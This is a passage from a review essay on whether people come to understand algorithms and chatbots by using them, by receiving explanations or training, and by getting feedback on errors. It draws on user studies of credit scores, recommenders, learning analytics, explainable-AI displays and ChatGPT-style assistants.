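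A loan officer could get similar results without waiting for any loan to be repaid if she wrote down her guess of each score before looking at it. This would test her knowledge of the algorithm's behaviour, but not of its errors.

Writing an explanation led 48% of the supervised participants to lower their ratings of their own understanding, but only 25% of the online participants, whose average rating did not fall significantly. Chromik and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. The supervised participants spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations they were given and 10.9 minutes writing their own, compared with 3.8 and 6.7 minutes for the online participants. The researchers recruited the two groups differently, so effort may not be the only reason.

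Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how people come to overestimate their understanding. They often turned unusual cases into simple, memorable rules. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which left out other inputs that mattered, such as gender. Some also found it hard to decide when an unusual case justified a general rule.

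The test scores may understate what people knew. The average online prediction was 1.22 ranges away from the correct one, and the average supervised prediction 1.07, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so many wrong answers were close. In the two questions with three requests, the requests differed only in inputs with medium or small effects, so knowing the most important input did not help. Someone who understood the relative importance of the main inputs, and so deserved a 4 on the scale, could still have done badly on the test.

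### Why ratings fall

People may lower their rating of how well they understand something because they discover that they understood less than they thought, but ratings can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the thing being rated. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained how one of them worked, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and for the others. For example, after trying to explain how a helicopter works, people rated their understanding of zippers lower than before.

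In a second experiment with 327 people, some participants typed a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings of the devices also fell, by about half as much as the ratings of people who had given an explanation. A third experiment included topics such as snow, earthquakes and trade with China, and ratings again fell in both groups. People who had explained speedometers said afterwards that they understood speedometers better but each of the other topics less.

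Meyers and colleagues discuss several reasons why ratings might fall even when people explain nothing. People may think more carefully the second time, or take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Failing to explain one thing may make them doubt their knowledge in general. They may also change their idea of what "understanding" means. The researchers tried to prevent this in the second experiment by telling people from the start to consider whether they could explain, step by step, how each device worked, but ratings still fell.

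These results weaken one part of the evidence from Chromik and colleagues. The supervised participants' average rating fell by 0.65 points after they had written about the model. Some of this fall may have been general self-doubt, perhaps increased by a researcher's presence, and no comparison group wrote about something else. Repeated rating alone probably explains little of the fall, because in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, ratings from people who explained nothing fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be roughly 0.1 points here.

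Self-doubt caused by writing or by repeated rating is a less convincing explanation for why ratings fell after the test results. The online participants had already rated themselves after exploring the explanations, after writing and after taking the test, and their ratings had barely changed. Their average rating fell by one point only after they saw their results. How much people lowered their ratings also depended on how many questions they had answered correctly.

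Discouragement could produce the same pattern, because someone who gets two questions out of eight right will be more disappointed than someone who gets five. A researcher could test this by giving some participants equally bad results in an unrelated quiz. If their ratings of the algorithm fell as much, discouragement could explain the pattern by itself.

People may also have changed their standard for understanding. The descriptions on the scale made this less likely, but a test of only predictions could lead people to judge their understanding by how well they predicted. A participant who rated herself 4 because she knew which inputs mattered most could then lower her rating to 3, even though she had been right about the inputs. But the results also included the correct explanation for each request, so she could have learned that she was wrong about the inputs. If so, she may have understood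 the model better at the end than when she gave herself the higher rating.

Most participants agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their understanding of the AI (85% of the supervised group and 69% of the online group). This suggests that many were not merely discouraged, but it is another self-rating and doesn't show that their final ratings were correct.

### How large is the gap?

Average ratings fell by 1.11 points online and 0.87 points in the supervised group between the stage with explanations and the end of the study. These falls are about 0.8 and 0.7 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the half a standard deviation calculated from Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. But they measure how much people changed their ratings, not how far the original ratings were from people's actual understanding. Zanwar's study can't be used to estimate that gap either, because it has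 no test score to compare with the ratings.

Participants' reactions to their test results give a rough estimate of how much they overestimated themselves. Chromik and colleagues report that supervised participants who answered four of the eight questions correctly did not lower their ratings, while online participants lowered theirs even after answering five correctly. If people lower their ratings when they do worse than they expected, the supervised participants expected at most about four correct answers, and the online participants expected more than five. The actual averages were 2.85 and 2.66 respectively, so the supervised group overestimated its score by at most about one question, and the online group by more than two.

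This estimate assumes that people with high scores had the same expectations as everyone else. It also depends on very few people, because scores of five were rare. Still, it fits another result. Online participants were more confident in their individual predictions than supervised participants, even though their predictions were further from the correct answers.

Measurement error can make the gap look larger among people with low scores. On an eight-question test with so much guessing, many low scorers were unlucky and knew more than their scores suggest, so they will seem to have overestimated themselves even if their ratings were reasonable. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this effect, called regression to the mean, explains part of the finding that people with little skill overestimate their abilities, though researchers disagree about how much. Regression to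 the mean does not explain why a whole group, on average, expects a higher score than it gets.

An average gap also doesn't show whether the people who feel they understand most actually know most. Baer and colleagues found such a link in only one of their four groups, and research on other subjects has produced conflicting results. *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* reports that people who knew more about the COVID-19 virus or cold viruses rated their own knowledge lower, possibly because they were more aware of what remains unknown. But in *How causal information affects decisions*, people who were very confident in their answer to a question about managing diabetes had nearly six times the odds of being right as people who were somewhat confident. For a question about body weight, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

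In the study of viruses, people rated their knowledge of a whole subject, while in the study of health decisions they rated an answer they had just given. If the same difference applies to algorithms, a loan officer's confidence in her prediction of a particular score may be a better guide to what she knows than her rating of how well she understands the algorithm.

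## Do explanations and training teach what use alone does not?

A bank can do more than let its loan officers infer how a credit-scoring algorithm works from the scores it produces. It can teach them how the algorithm works before they start using it, let them change an applicant's details to see how the score changes, or show an explanation beside every score. Each of these could improve what officers know about the algorithm, how well they feel they understand it, or both.

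### A lesson before use

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, compared people who only used an algorithm with people who were also taught how it worked. They built an internet radio service, AuPair, in which listeners started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs or adding instructions, such as a preference for garage rock. All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on operating the service. Thirty of them spent another 15 minutes learning how it worked, including how it used the words people write about artists to decide which artists are similar. The method gives more weight to a word that few artists share, so "Merseybeat" steers a station better than "oldies". Everyone could then use AuPair freely for the rest of the five-day study.

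On the first and last days, participants answered the same six questions. For each, they chose which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. A right answer earned 1 to 4 points and a wrong one lost 1 to 4, depending on how many options the participant had felt able to rule out. The group that had the extra lesson scored significantly higher on both days, even when the researchers ignored this measure of confidence. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days.

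Participants also rated how confident they were that they understood the recommender, on a scale from 1 to 7. The untaught group's average rose from 4.5 to 5.25, while the taught group's went from 5.6 to 5.3. By the end, people who had only used the service were about as confident as people who had taken the lesson, although they still knew less about how to control the recommender.

This is unusually direct evidence that use can increase perceived understanding without increasing actual understanding, but it has weaknesses. Kulesza and colleagues tested the difference between the groups on each day but do not report a test of the untaught group's rise. No group rated its understanding twice without using AuPair in between. Six questions could also miss a small gain in knowledge, or knowledge of a different kind, such as which songs a station was likely to play. Not all the untaught listeners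 felt that they understood the service. The negative adjectives they chose to describe it included "confusing" and "complex", while the taught group was more likely to call it "simplistic".

The lesson may have helped people learn from using the system afterwards. In the taught group, those who made more adjustments to their stations or checked the details of more songs tended to improve more on the test (a correlation of 0.39), but the untaught group showed no such relationship (0.01). Someone who knows that rare words have more influence can try one and make sense of the result, while someone who doesn't just hears different songs. But the taught listeners who experimented most may have been the most interested to begin with. Kulesza and colleagues mention earlier research in which repeated use did teach people the most noticeable aspects of how gesture-recognition systems worked.

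### Teaching people where an algorithm fails

Onboarding, which means teaching people about a system before they start to use it, can also cover the system's limits. Yeh, Cowit and Howley (2023), in *Designing for Student Understanding of Learning Analytics Algorithms*, created an online lesson about Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, an algorithm that teaching software uses to estimate whether a student has mastered a skill. If the algorithm puts the chance that a student knows the skill at p, then after a correct answer it changes this to

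p × (1 − slip) / [p × (1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess],

where "slip" is the chance that someone who knows the skill answers wrongly, and "guess" is the chance that someone who doesn't know it answers correctly. With p at 0.4, slip at 0.1 and guess at 0.2, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. The algorithm then adds a little for what the student may have learned from the question. Nothing in the calculation depends on time, so the estimate is the same after a summer holiday as before it, even if the student has forgotten everything.

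The lesson taught all participants how the algorithm works. Some then did four interactive modules on its limits, such as its failure to account for forgetting. Others saw a short summary of the same limits, and the rest saw nothing about them. Among the 64 undergraduates in the analysis, average scores on questions about the limits were 94% with the modules, 92% with the summary and 88% with neither. The group with neither did significantly worse than the other two, after the researchers adjusted for how well people understood the rest of the algorithm.

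Teaching the limits therefore helped, though there was little room for improvement. The 88% may be because either people could work out most of the limits from the mechanism or the questions were easy. The study doesn't show how the lesson compares with use, because no group learned about the algorithm just by using it. Only 74 of the 197 recruits completed the tests satisfactorily, and Yeh and colleagues later excluded ten of those.

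People who saw the short summary knew almost as much about the algorithm's limits as those who did the modules, but they trusted the algorithm less than either of the other groups and thought the lesson was less effective. A bank that judged its training by officers' opinions of it might conclude that the summary had failed.

Cabrera and colleagues tried giving people information about an AI's failures while they worked. In their experiment, 225 people identified fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite photographs or named birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI's suggestions, and some had the suggestions plus notes on the kinds of cases the AI handled badly, such as two species of woodpecker that it confused 80% of the time. Of the 30 cases each person saw, the AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, but only two of the five in one difficult group and one of the five in the other.

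With reviews and birds, people who had the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any task than that of people who had only the AI. With satellite photographs, people who worked alone were already right about 90% of the time, and neither form of help made a significant difference.

The notes helped most with the woodpeckers. People who had only the AI's suggestions labelled these birds less accurately than people with no help, and the notes removed this disadvantage. But the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews that the AI often got wrong. In one group of these, reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was wrong 80% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, participants could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite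 of what the AI suggested.

The accuracy of people with notes rose significantly over the session, by about 18 percentage points for reviews and 9 for birds. Some of this gain may have come from learning about the AI, but some probably came from learning about reviews and birds. The experiment measured how well people did with a note on the screen, so it doesn't show what they would have known about the AI's errors without one. It also didn't measure how well people felt they understood the AI. The notes did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

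Notes like these could tell loan officers about errors they would rarely encounter themselves. A developer can calculate an algorithm's accuracy for farmers from thousands of cases, while one officer might see six farmers in a year. But someone first has to think of checking farmers, and the developer, like the officer, doesn't know whether rejected farmers would have repaid.

### Changing the inputs to see what happens

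In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), 199 online participants studied an algorithm that sorted applicants to a graduate programme into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The algorithm added up weighted values for 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades. One group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups each had a different display. Two displays were interactive, so people could change an applicant's attributes and see whether the decision changed. The other two were fixed, so people could only browse. One display of each kind also had a chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision.

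Participants then answered 12 test questions, some about what the algorithm would decide for a new applicant and others about how changing one attribute would affect the decision. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they understood the algorithm. The averages below come from the paper's regression results, and the times include both using the display and answering the questions.

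| What people had | Right out of 12 | Self-rating out of 7 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed display, no chart | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed display with chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive display, no chart | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive display with chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

The interactive displays increased both actual and perceived understanding. The chart added about one correct answer but did not significantly raise people's ratings of their own understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have led people to underestimate their understanding by showing them how complicated the algorithm was.

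The fixed display without a chart is the closest of these to ordinary use. It let people look through 20 applicants and the algorithm's decision on each. They correctly answered only about half a question more than people who had seen no decisions. The paper's text describes this gain as significant, but the regression results show that it was not. The algorithm had 15 weights, and the applicants differed in many attributes at once, so it was hard to tell from 20 decisions which attribute had made the difference. With the interactive display, people could change one attribute and keep the rest the same.

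The interactive groups also spent roughly twice as long as the group with only the list, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of changing the inputs from the benefit of spending more time. However, according to *Information That Matters*, Bove and colleagues later found the opposite effect when they tested interactive explanations of car insurance decisions. They suggested that the difference in subject might be the reason.

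Participants with more technical experience rated their understanding of the algorithm higher but did not score higher on the test. Those with a university degree answered about one more question correctly than those without, though both groups rated their understanding similarly.

### Explanations beside each output

Most research on explanations studies reasons shown with each output, which are simpler than a lesson or an interactive display. Users might learn from these reasons without extra training. But in the experiments with Vicki, which answers questions about photos, and with speech translation, this kind of extra information did not reliably help people predict the system's behaviour or catch its errors.

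Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations could reveal a simple defect. They used AI systems that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer in a sentence. For half of the items, they gave the systems a black-and-white version of the picture but showed participants the colour version, without telling them about the difference. They chose only questions that the systems had answered correctly with the colour picture. For the black-and-white items, they also required that the systems had answered incorrectly when the colour was removed. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. After each of 32 items, participants rated the system from 1 to 5 on its competence, its ability to recognise colours, shapes and materials, and its ability to understand the scene.

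These are the ratings for the black-and-white items, averaged across the systems:

| Ability | Answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| General scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

People who saw explanations gave higher ratings on everything, including colour, although all of these answers were wrong because the system could not see colour. The explanations often mentioned colours that the system had apparently guessed. For example, one system was given a black-and-white picture of a park or garden and explained its answer partly by saying that the trees were green, a guess likely to be right because trees usually are.

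Some of the increase may have been accurate, since the systems could still detect shapes and a higher rating for that ability may have been closer to the truth. People also rated colour lower than the other abilities whether or not they saw explanations, and the gap was slightly larger when they did (about 0.4 points, compared with 0.3). The explanations may have helped people slightly to identify the missing ability, while also making them think better of the system as a whole.

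The experiment is not a good test of what people learn over many cases. Each participant saw a mixture of answers from different systems, some with colour and some without, so they had no single system to learn about. Sieker and colleagues also asked about the system's abilities, not about how well people understood it.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from an explanation that is completely accurate. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of algorithms that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). There were four kinds:

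- A bar chart of how important each measurement was to the algorithm overall.
- A map of how one person's predicted risk would change if two of the measurements changed.
- A counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would lead to a different prediction for one person.
- The algorithm itself, as a formula or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first statement true or false. For example, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important measurement. It didn't show whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, because it gave BMI's importance but not the direction of its effect.

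| Explanation | Understood what it showed | Recognised what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Formula or tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimated from the paper's regression coefficients. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so people did worse than chance on the second kind of statement with three of the explanations. For instance, many who saw the map concluded that its two measurements were the most important of the seven, although Xuan and colleagues had picked those two at random from the ones the algorithm used.

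Participants found the map and the bar chart easier to understand than the other two, and read them more accurately. But finding an explanation easy did not stop them from reading too much into it. On statements that the explanations could not settle, people who answered wrongly were more confident on average than those who answered correctly. The difference was significant for the bar chart and for the formula or tree. Part of this difference may come from the test, since people who are unsure may be more likely to choose "cannot infer", which was the correct answer for these statements.

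Some people may also have answered from general knowledge. Anyone who has heard that a high BMI is linked to diabetes might say that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk, whatever the chart shows. They would be mistaken about what the chart shows, but the chart may not have caused the mistake. A loan officer could make the same mistake if she saw that "years in current job" was important and assumed that more years always lowered the score.

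In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose giving people a second explanation to prevent the most likely misreading of the first. In their example, one explanation of a predicted heart attack risk shows that cholesterol contributed most, so a patient might think that lowering it would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the first explanation shows that cholesterol does.

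The proposal measures what a second explanation Y adds to a first explanation X as

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount the two share. The shared part should be small but not zero, because people may be unable to connect two explanations that have nothing in common. A counterfactual for one patient and a chart of what matters across all patients would be a poor pair for this reason. The formula is more of a guide than a calculation, since the paper suggests several rough ways to measure H, such as length or the number of inputs. Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested with users whether the pairs prevent misunderstandings. A second explanation also takes effort to read, and people could read too much into that one as well.

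Explanations can also make people aware of what they don't know. In *Information That Matters*, more people lowered their self-ratings than raised them after questioning an examiner about an algorithmic system. One person who gave a lower rating, an employment counsellor, had been convinced by the algorithm at first but now felt that something was missing. Several participants said they had not understood everything important but could not say what they lacked. Others wanted to see the system in practice before they felt sure, so explanations alone were not enough for them. The study did not test what participants had learned.

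### Why the results conflict

One reason is that an explanation of a single output may reveal little about how the algorithm behaves in general. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of experiments with users, Ma (2024) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global explanations, which concern the algorithm's overall logic. Suppose a credit score adds two risk points for every £1,000 of debt, but only for applicants who have been in their job for less than two years. A loan officer reads an explanation that one applicant's £6,000 of debt added 12 points to her score. She has been in her job for one year. The officer may expect the same debt to add 12 points for the next applicant, but that applicant has been in his job for five years, so his debt adds nothing.

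Both explanations are true, but the officer now has to work out which of the other inputs made the difference. If the algorithm had added two points per £1,000 for everyone, the first explanation would have taught her the rule for debt. Interactive displays have a similar limit. A user can change each of 15 attributes in turn, but an effect that depends on two attributes together may appear only when she changes both, and there are 105 pairs to try.

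Explanations also differ in how accurately they describe the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues could show exactly how much each attribute contributed because their algorithm was a simple sum. The picture systems that Sieker and colleagues used had learned to write explanations by imitating examples, some written by people and others generated by computer. These explanations could sound reasonable without describing how the system had reached its answer, so a user who studied them carefully might learn a false account of the system.

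The studies also tested different things, and Ma notes that researchers with similar aims often measure the effects of explanations differently. Cheng and colleagues asked people to predict an algorithm's decisions, Xuan and colleagues asked what people could conclude from an explanation, and Cabrera and colleagues measured how accurately people worked with an AI. A person could do well on one of these tests and badly on another, as people who saw the decision rule did in the credit study for the UK's financial regulator.

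Still, explanations taught people things they would have struggled to learn from outputs alone. In the admissions study, the best display raised scores by nearly three correct answers out of 12 within about 12 minutes. When people learned to predict an AI's labels for curves, only the group with fully accurate heatmaps did much better than chance. These gains were in knowledge of behaviour or mechanism, which the explanations covered. Perceived understanding can also rise when people have learned much less, as it did when online participants in Chromik and colleagues' study explored explanations of loan predictions.

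Explaining how an algorithm works can help people find its errors if they know enough about the task to see what is wrong with the method. A teacher who learns that Bayesian Knowledge Tracing ignores time can predict that it will overestimate what her students know after the summer, because she knows that students forget. A loan officer who learns that a credit score ignores seasonal income could similarly predict that it will misjudge fruit pickers, but only if she knows that their income is seasonal.

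## Does using a chatbot teach people where it fails?

A credit score has one purpose, so a loan officer who learns that it is inaccurate for fruit pickers can use that knowledge whenever another fruit picker applies. A chatbot such as ChatGPT will attempt almost any task. The loan officer might ask it to explain a contract one day and to work out a repayment schedule the next. Learning how well it explains contracts may not help her predict how well it does arithmetic, and she sees far fewer answers of each kind than she sees credit scores.

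A user can't assume that the same tasks are hard for a chatbot as for people. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) mentions that ChatGPT passed a business school exam but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier". The paper also cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

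A chatbot's wrong answers can also be as fluent as its right ones. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with reasoning questions, students accepted wrong advice more often after discussing a question with the AI than after reading a one-line recommendation. Developers also often replace the model behind a chatbot, which can make what users have learned about it false, as happened to players of the Marvin game.

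### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, so people use the answers they have seen to guess how it will do on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) write b(x | f) for the probability a person gives model f of answering question x correctly before she sees any answers. After she sees its answer to a different question, x′, her probability becomes b(x | x′, f). Vafa and colleagues call this the human generalization function.

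Suppose the loan officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot will get a repayment schedule right. She then sees it explain a contract clause correctly and raises her estimate to 80%. Here x is the schedule, x′ is the clause, b(x | f) is 0.6 and b(x | x′, f) is 0.8. If a correct schedule saves her 10 minutes and a wrong one loses her 30, she initially expects to lose 6 minutes by using the chatbot (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30). After seeing the clause, she expects to gain 2 minutes (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), so she asks for the schedule. If the chatbot is good at contracts but bad at arithmetic, seeing it explain the clause correctly has led her to use it for a task it does badly.

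More generally, if a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, she should use the chatbot only when she thinks its chance of being right is at least α / (1 + α). In this example α is 3, so the threshold is 75%.

Vafa and colleagues show that, for this reason, a more capable model can perform worse in use. In their example, one model can answer every arithmetic question but nothing else. Another can also answer every question about multivariable calculus, but none about single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user tries the weaker model, realises that it can only do arithmetic, and asks it only arithmetic questions, so every answer she gets is right. She then sees the stronger model solve a hard calculus problem and concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%. She gets 100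 more right answers than the weaker model would have given her, but also 100 wrong ones, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

To find out how people generalise in practice, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. Each online participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw an answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs for which people would. BERT's predictions suggest that wrong answers have more influence than right ones. On average, the predicted chance that a person would revise an estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

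Some of the revisions were mistaken. When people saw a correct answer to an economics question that involved a calculation, they became more confident that the model could do simple arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered the economics question correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly identified which position one football player held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about her teammate.

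Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate which questions people would expect each of eight language models to answer correctly, and scored each model on how well those expectations matched the questions it could answer. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes were weighted so heavily that a user should be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

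This is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. GPT-4 still came first when the threshold was 90%, and the scores at 99% are nearly the same for all eight models. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model's wrong answers. By that measure, people would have given wrong answers from both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right. Making fewer mistakes does not raise a model's score. The more important result for users is that people so often expected the models to succeed on questions they failed.

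The participants saw only one answer before they revised an estimate, and they did not know which model it came from. Their judgements show how people generalise from very little experience, but not whether more experience would correct those judgements.

### Judging a chatbot by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux think that people judge a chatbot much as they would judge a student. They assume that it has a single level of ability and that whatever is hard for people is hard for the chatbot too. Success on a hard problem then seems to be strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one strong evidence of low ability. The theory expresses how hard a person thinks a problem is for the AI as

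perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose 80% of people fail a problem and the AI fails it 20% of the time. Someone with a λ of 0 correctly expects the AI to fail 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 1 expects 80%, and someone with a λ of 0.5 expects 50%.

To test this, the researchers needed problems whose difficulty for people was unrelated to their difficulty for ChatGPT. They gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult in their online sample. Its failure rate was about a fifth whether people found the problems easy or hard.

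In December 2023, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving ten of these problems each. Their average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the problems that people found easiest and 65% on the hardest. Like the players in Kelly and colleagues' trivia quiz, they had a better idea of the AI's overall accuracy than of its strengths and weaknesses. Another 222 people estimated the chances of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from about 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest. So people expected ChatGPT to do much worse on the problems that humans find hard, though the drop they expected was smaller than for a person.

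The researchers also showed people whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, then asked them again to estimate how it would do on a different, hard one. A success raised people's estimates more if the first problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. When 10 percentage points more people had failed the first problem, a success raised estimates by about 1.6 points more, and a failure lowered them by about 0.8 points less. How hard a problem was for people had no relation to ChatGPT's results, so these differences did not make people's estimates more accurate.

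ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that human difficulty is irrelevant to every model. If a newer chatbot fails mainly on problems that people also find hard, using human difficulty to predict its failures will serve its users well. But users need to find out which kind of chatbot they have.

### Sixty rounds with feedback

In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether repeated use corrects such beliefs. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a mathematics problem, chose whether a person or an AI should solve it, and learned whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. After the 60 rounds, participants made a final choice for ten more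 problems of each kind.

For 59 participants, the researchers made the AI seem human by naming it Morgan, giving it a human-like logo and making its sample answers appear as if someone were typing them. For another 58, they described the AI as a "black box" and removed all such features.

| Final choice | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only (the best plan) | 55% | 73% |
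| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |

Most people in both groups found the best plan, so they learned something from the feedback. But a third of those who worked with Morgan also gave it the problems that people were better at. Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation is that someone who believes in a single level of ability sees the AI beat people on hard problems and concludes that it must beat them on easy ones too. In their mathematical model, a person who fully holds this belief never settles on using the AI for only one kind of problem, however many results she sees.

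Bad luck could explain some of the wrong choices. A participant who gave 15 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI would, by chance, see the AI do at least as well as people about 30% of the time. The mistake also made little difference to scores, since using the AI for the ten easy problems in the final choice meant only 1.2 fewer correct answers on average (7.8 − 6.6). Neither point explains why people chose better with the black box. People did expect less of the black box at the start, but the difference in how many used the AI for everything remained after the researchers took this into account.

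Whether the black box helped people find the best plan is less certain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer participants used the AI for everything when it was a black box, but the share who chose the best plan was no higher. Dreyfuss and Raux think many had misjudged which problems were hard for people, and for the later sample they labelled the problems as "grade school" and "high school" level. The two versions of the AI also differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether the name, the logo or something else affected people's choices.

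### Strange mistakes

A mistake that no person would make can put people off a chatbot that is usually right. In July and August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux studied reactions to Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey uses a language model to match each question with one from a prepared list, then displays an answer that the site's staff have checked. The answers are therefore sound, but Dewey sometimes displays one to a different question from the one the user asked.

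The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey. Its answers were useful in the first three and useless in the last two. Half of the participants saw useless answers that were mistakes a person might make. For example, Dewey answered a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as advice on brands of baby food in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless.

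People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. 49% chose Dewey after reasonable mistakes, compared with 39% after strange ones. Over the next three weeks, about 15 people (3.3%) used Dewey after seeing reasonable mistakes, and about 6 (1.3%) after seeing strange ones. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strange mistakes were no worse a sign of Dewey's usefulness, because its measure of similarity differs from a person's and most of its answers are very useful. But the parents only read five conversations, which the researchers had picked. Someone who used Dewey every week might learn that it is usually right, unless a strange mistake made her stop using it.

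*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, published in April 2026, reports a different reaction. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with branches. Before each result, they predicted whether the tool would succeed. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success.

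The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly by the type of diagram the tool had failed on, averaging 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones. Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on complex ones did. They also led to lower bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only after five errors, and the researchers had not planned that comparison.

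People also responded weakly to the number of errors. They bid 27 cents when the tool had succeeded on 90% of the diagrams and 21 cents when it had succeeded on 50%. If they bid exactly what they expected to win, they saw a 54% chance of success in the first case and a 42% chance in the second. The bids are only a rough guide to beliefs, though, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well. Many people also bid cautiously when they might lose money.

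The paper suggests that a user's reaction depends on whether the tool's strengths match what she expected and how clearly she can see them. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do. The diagram errors were easy to understand because they all fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and the tasks appeared in order of difficulty. Dewey's mistakes had no obvious pattern. This could explain why strange mistakes hurt Dewey more than simple ones hurt the diagram tool, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested this by varying how clear the pattern is. The main comparison in the diagram experiment also used each person's average bid, which measures how willing people were to use the tool but not whether they had learned to avoid the diagrams it got wrong.

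### Fluent answers and faulty suggestions

Users also have to judge each answer, and a chatbot's wording can make this harder. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely answers from three language models were to be correct. According to a summary by Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, the experiments had 301 participants, and longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

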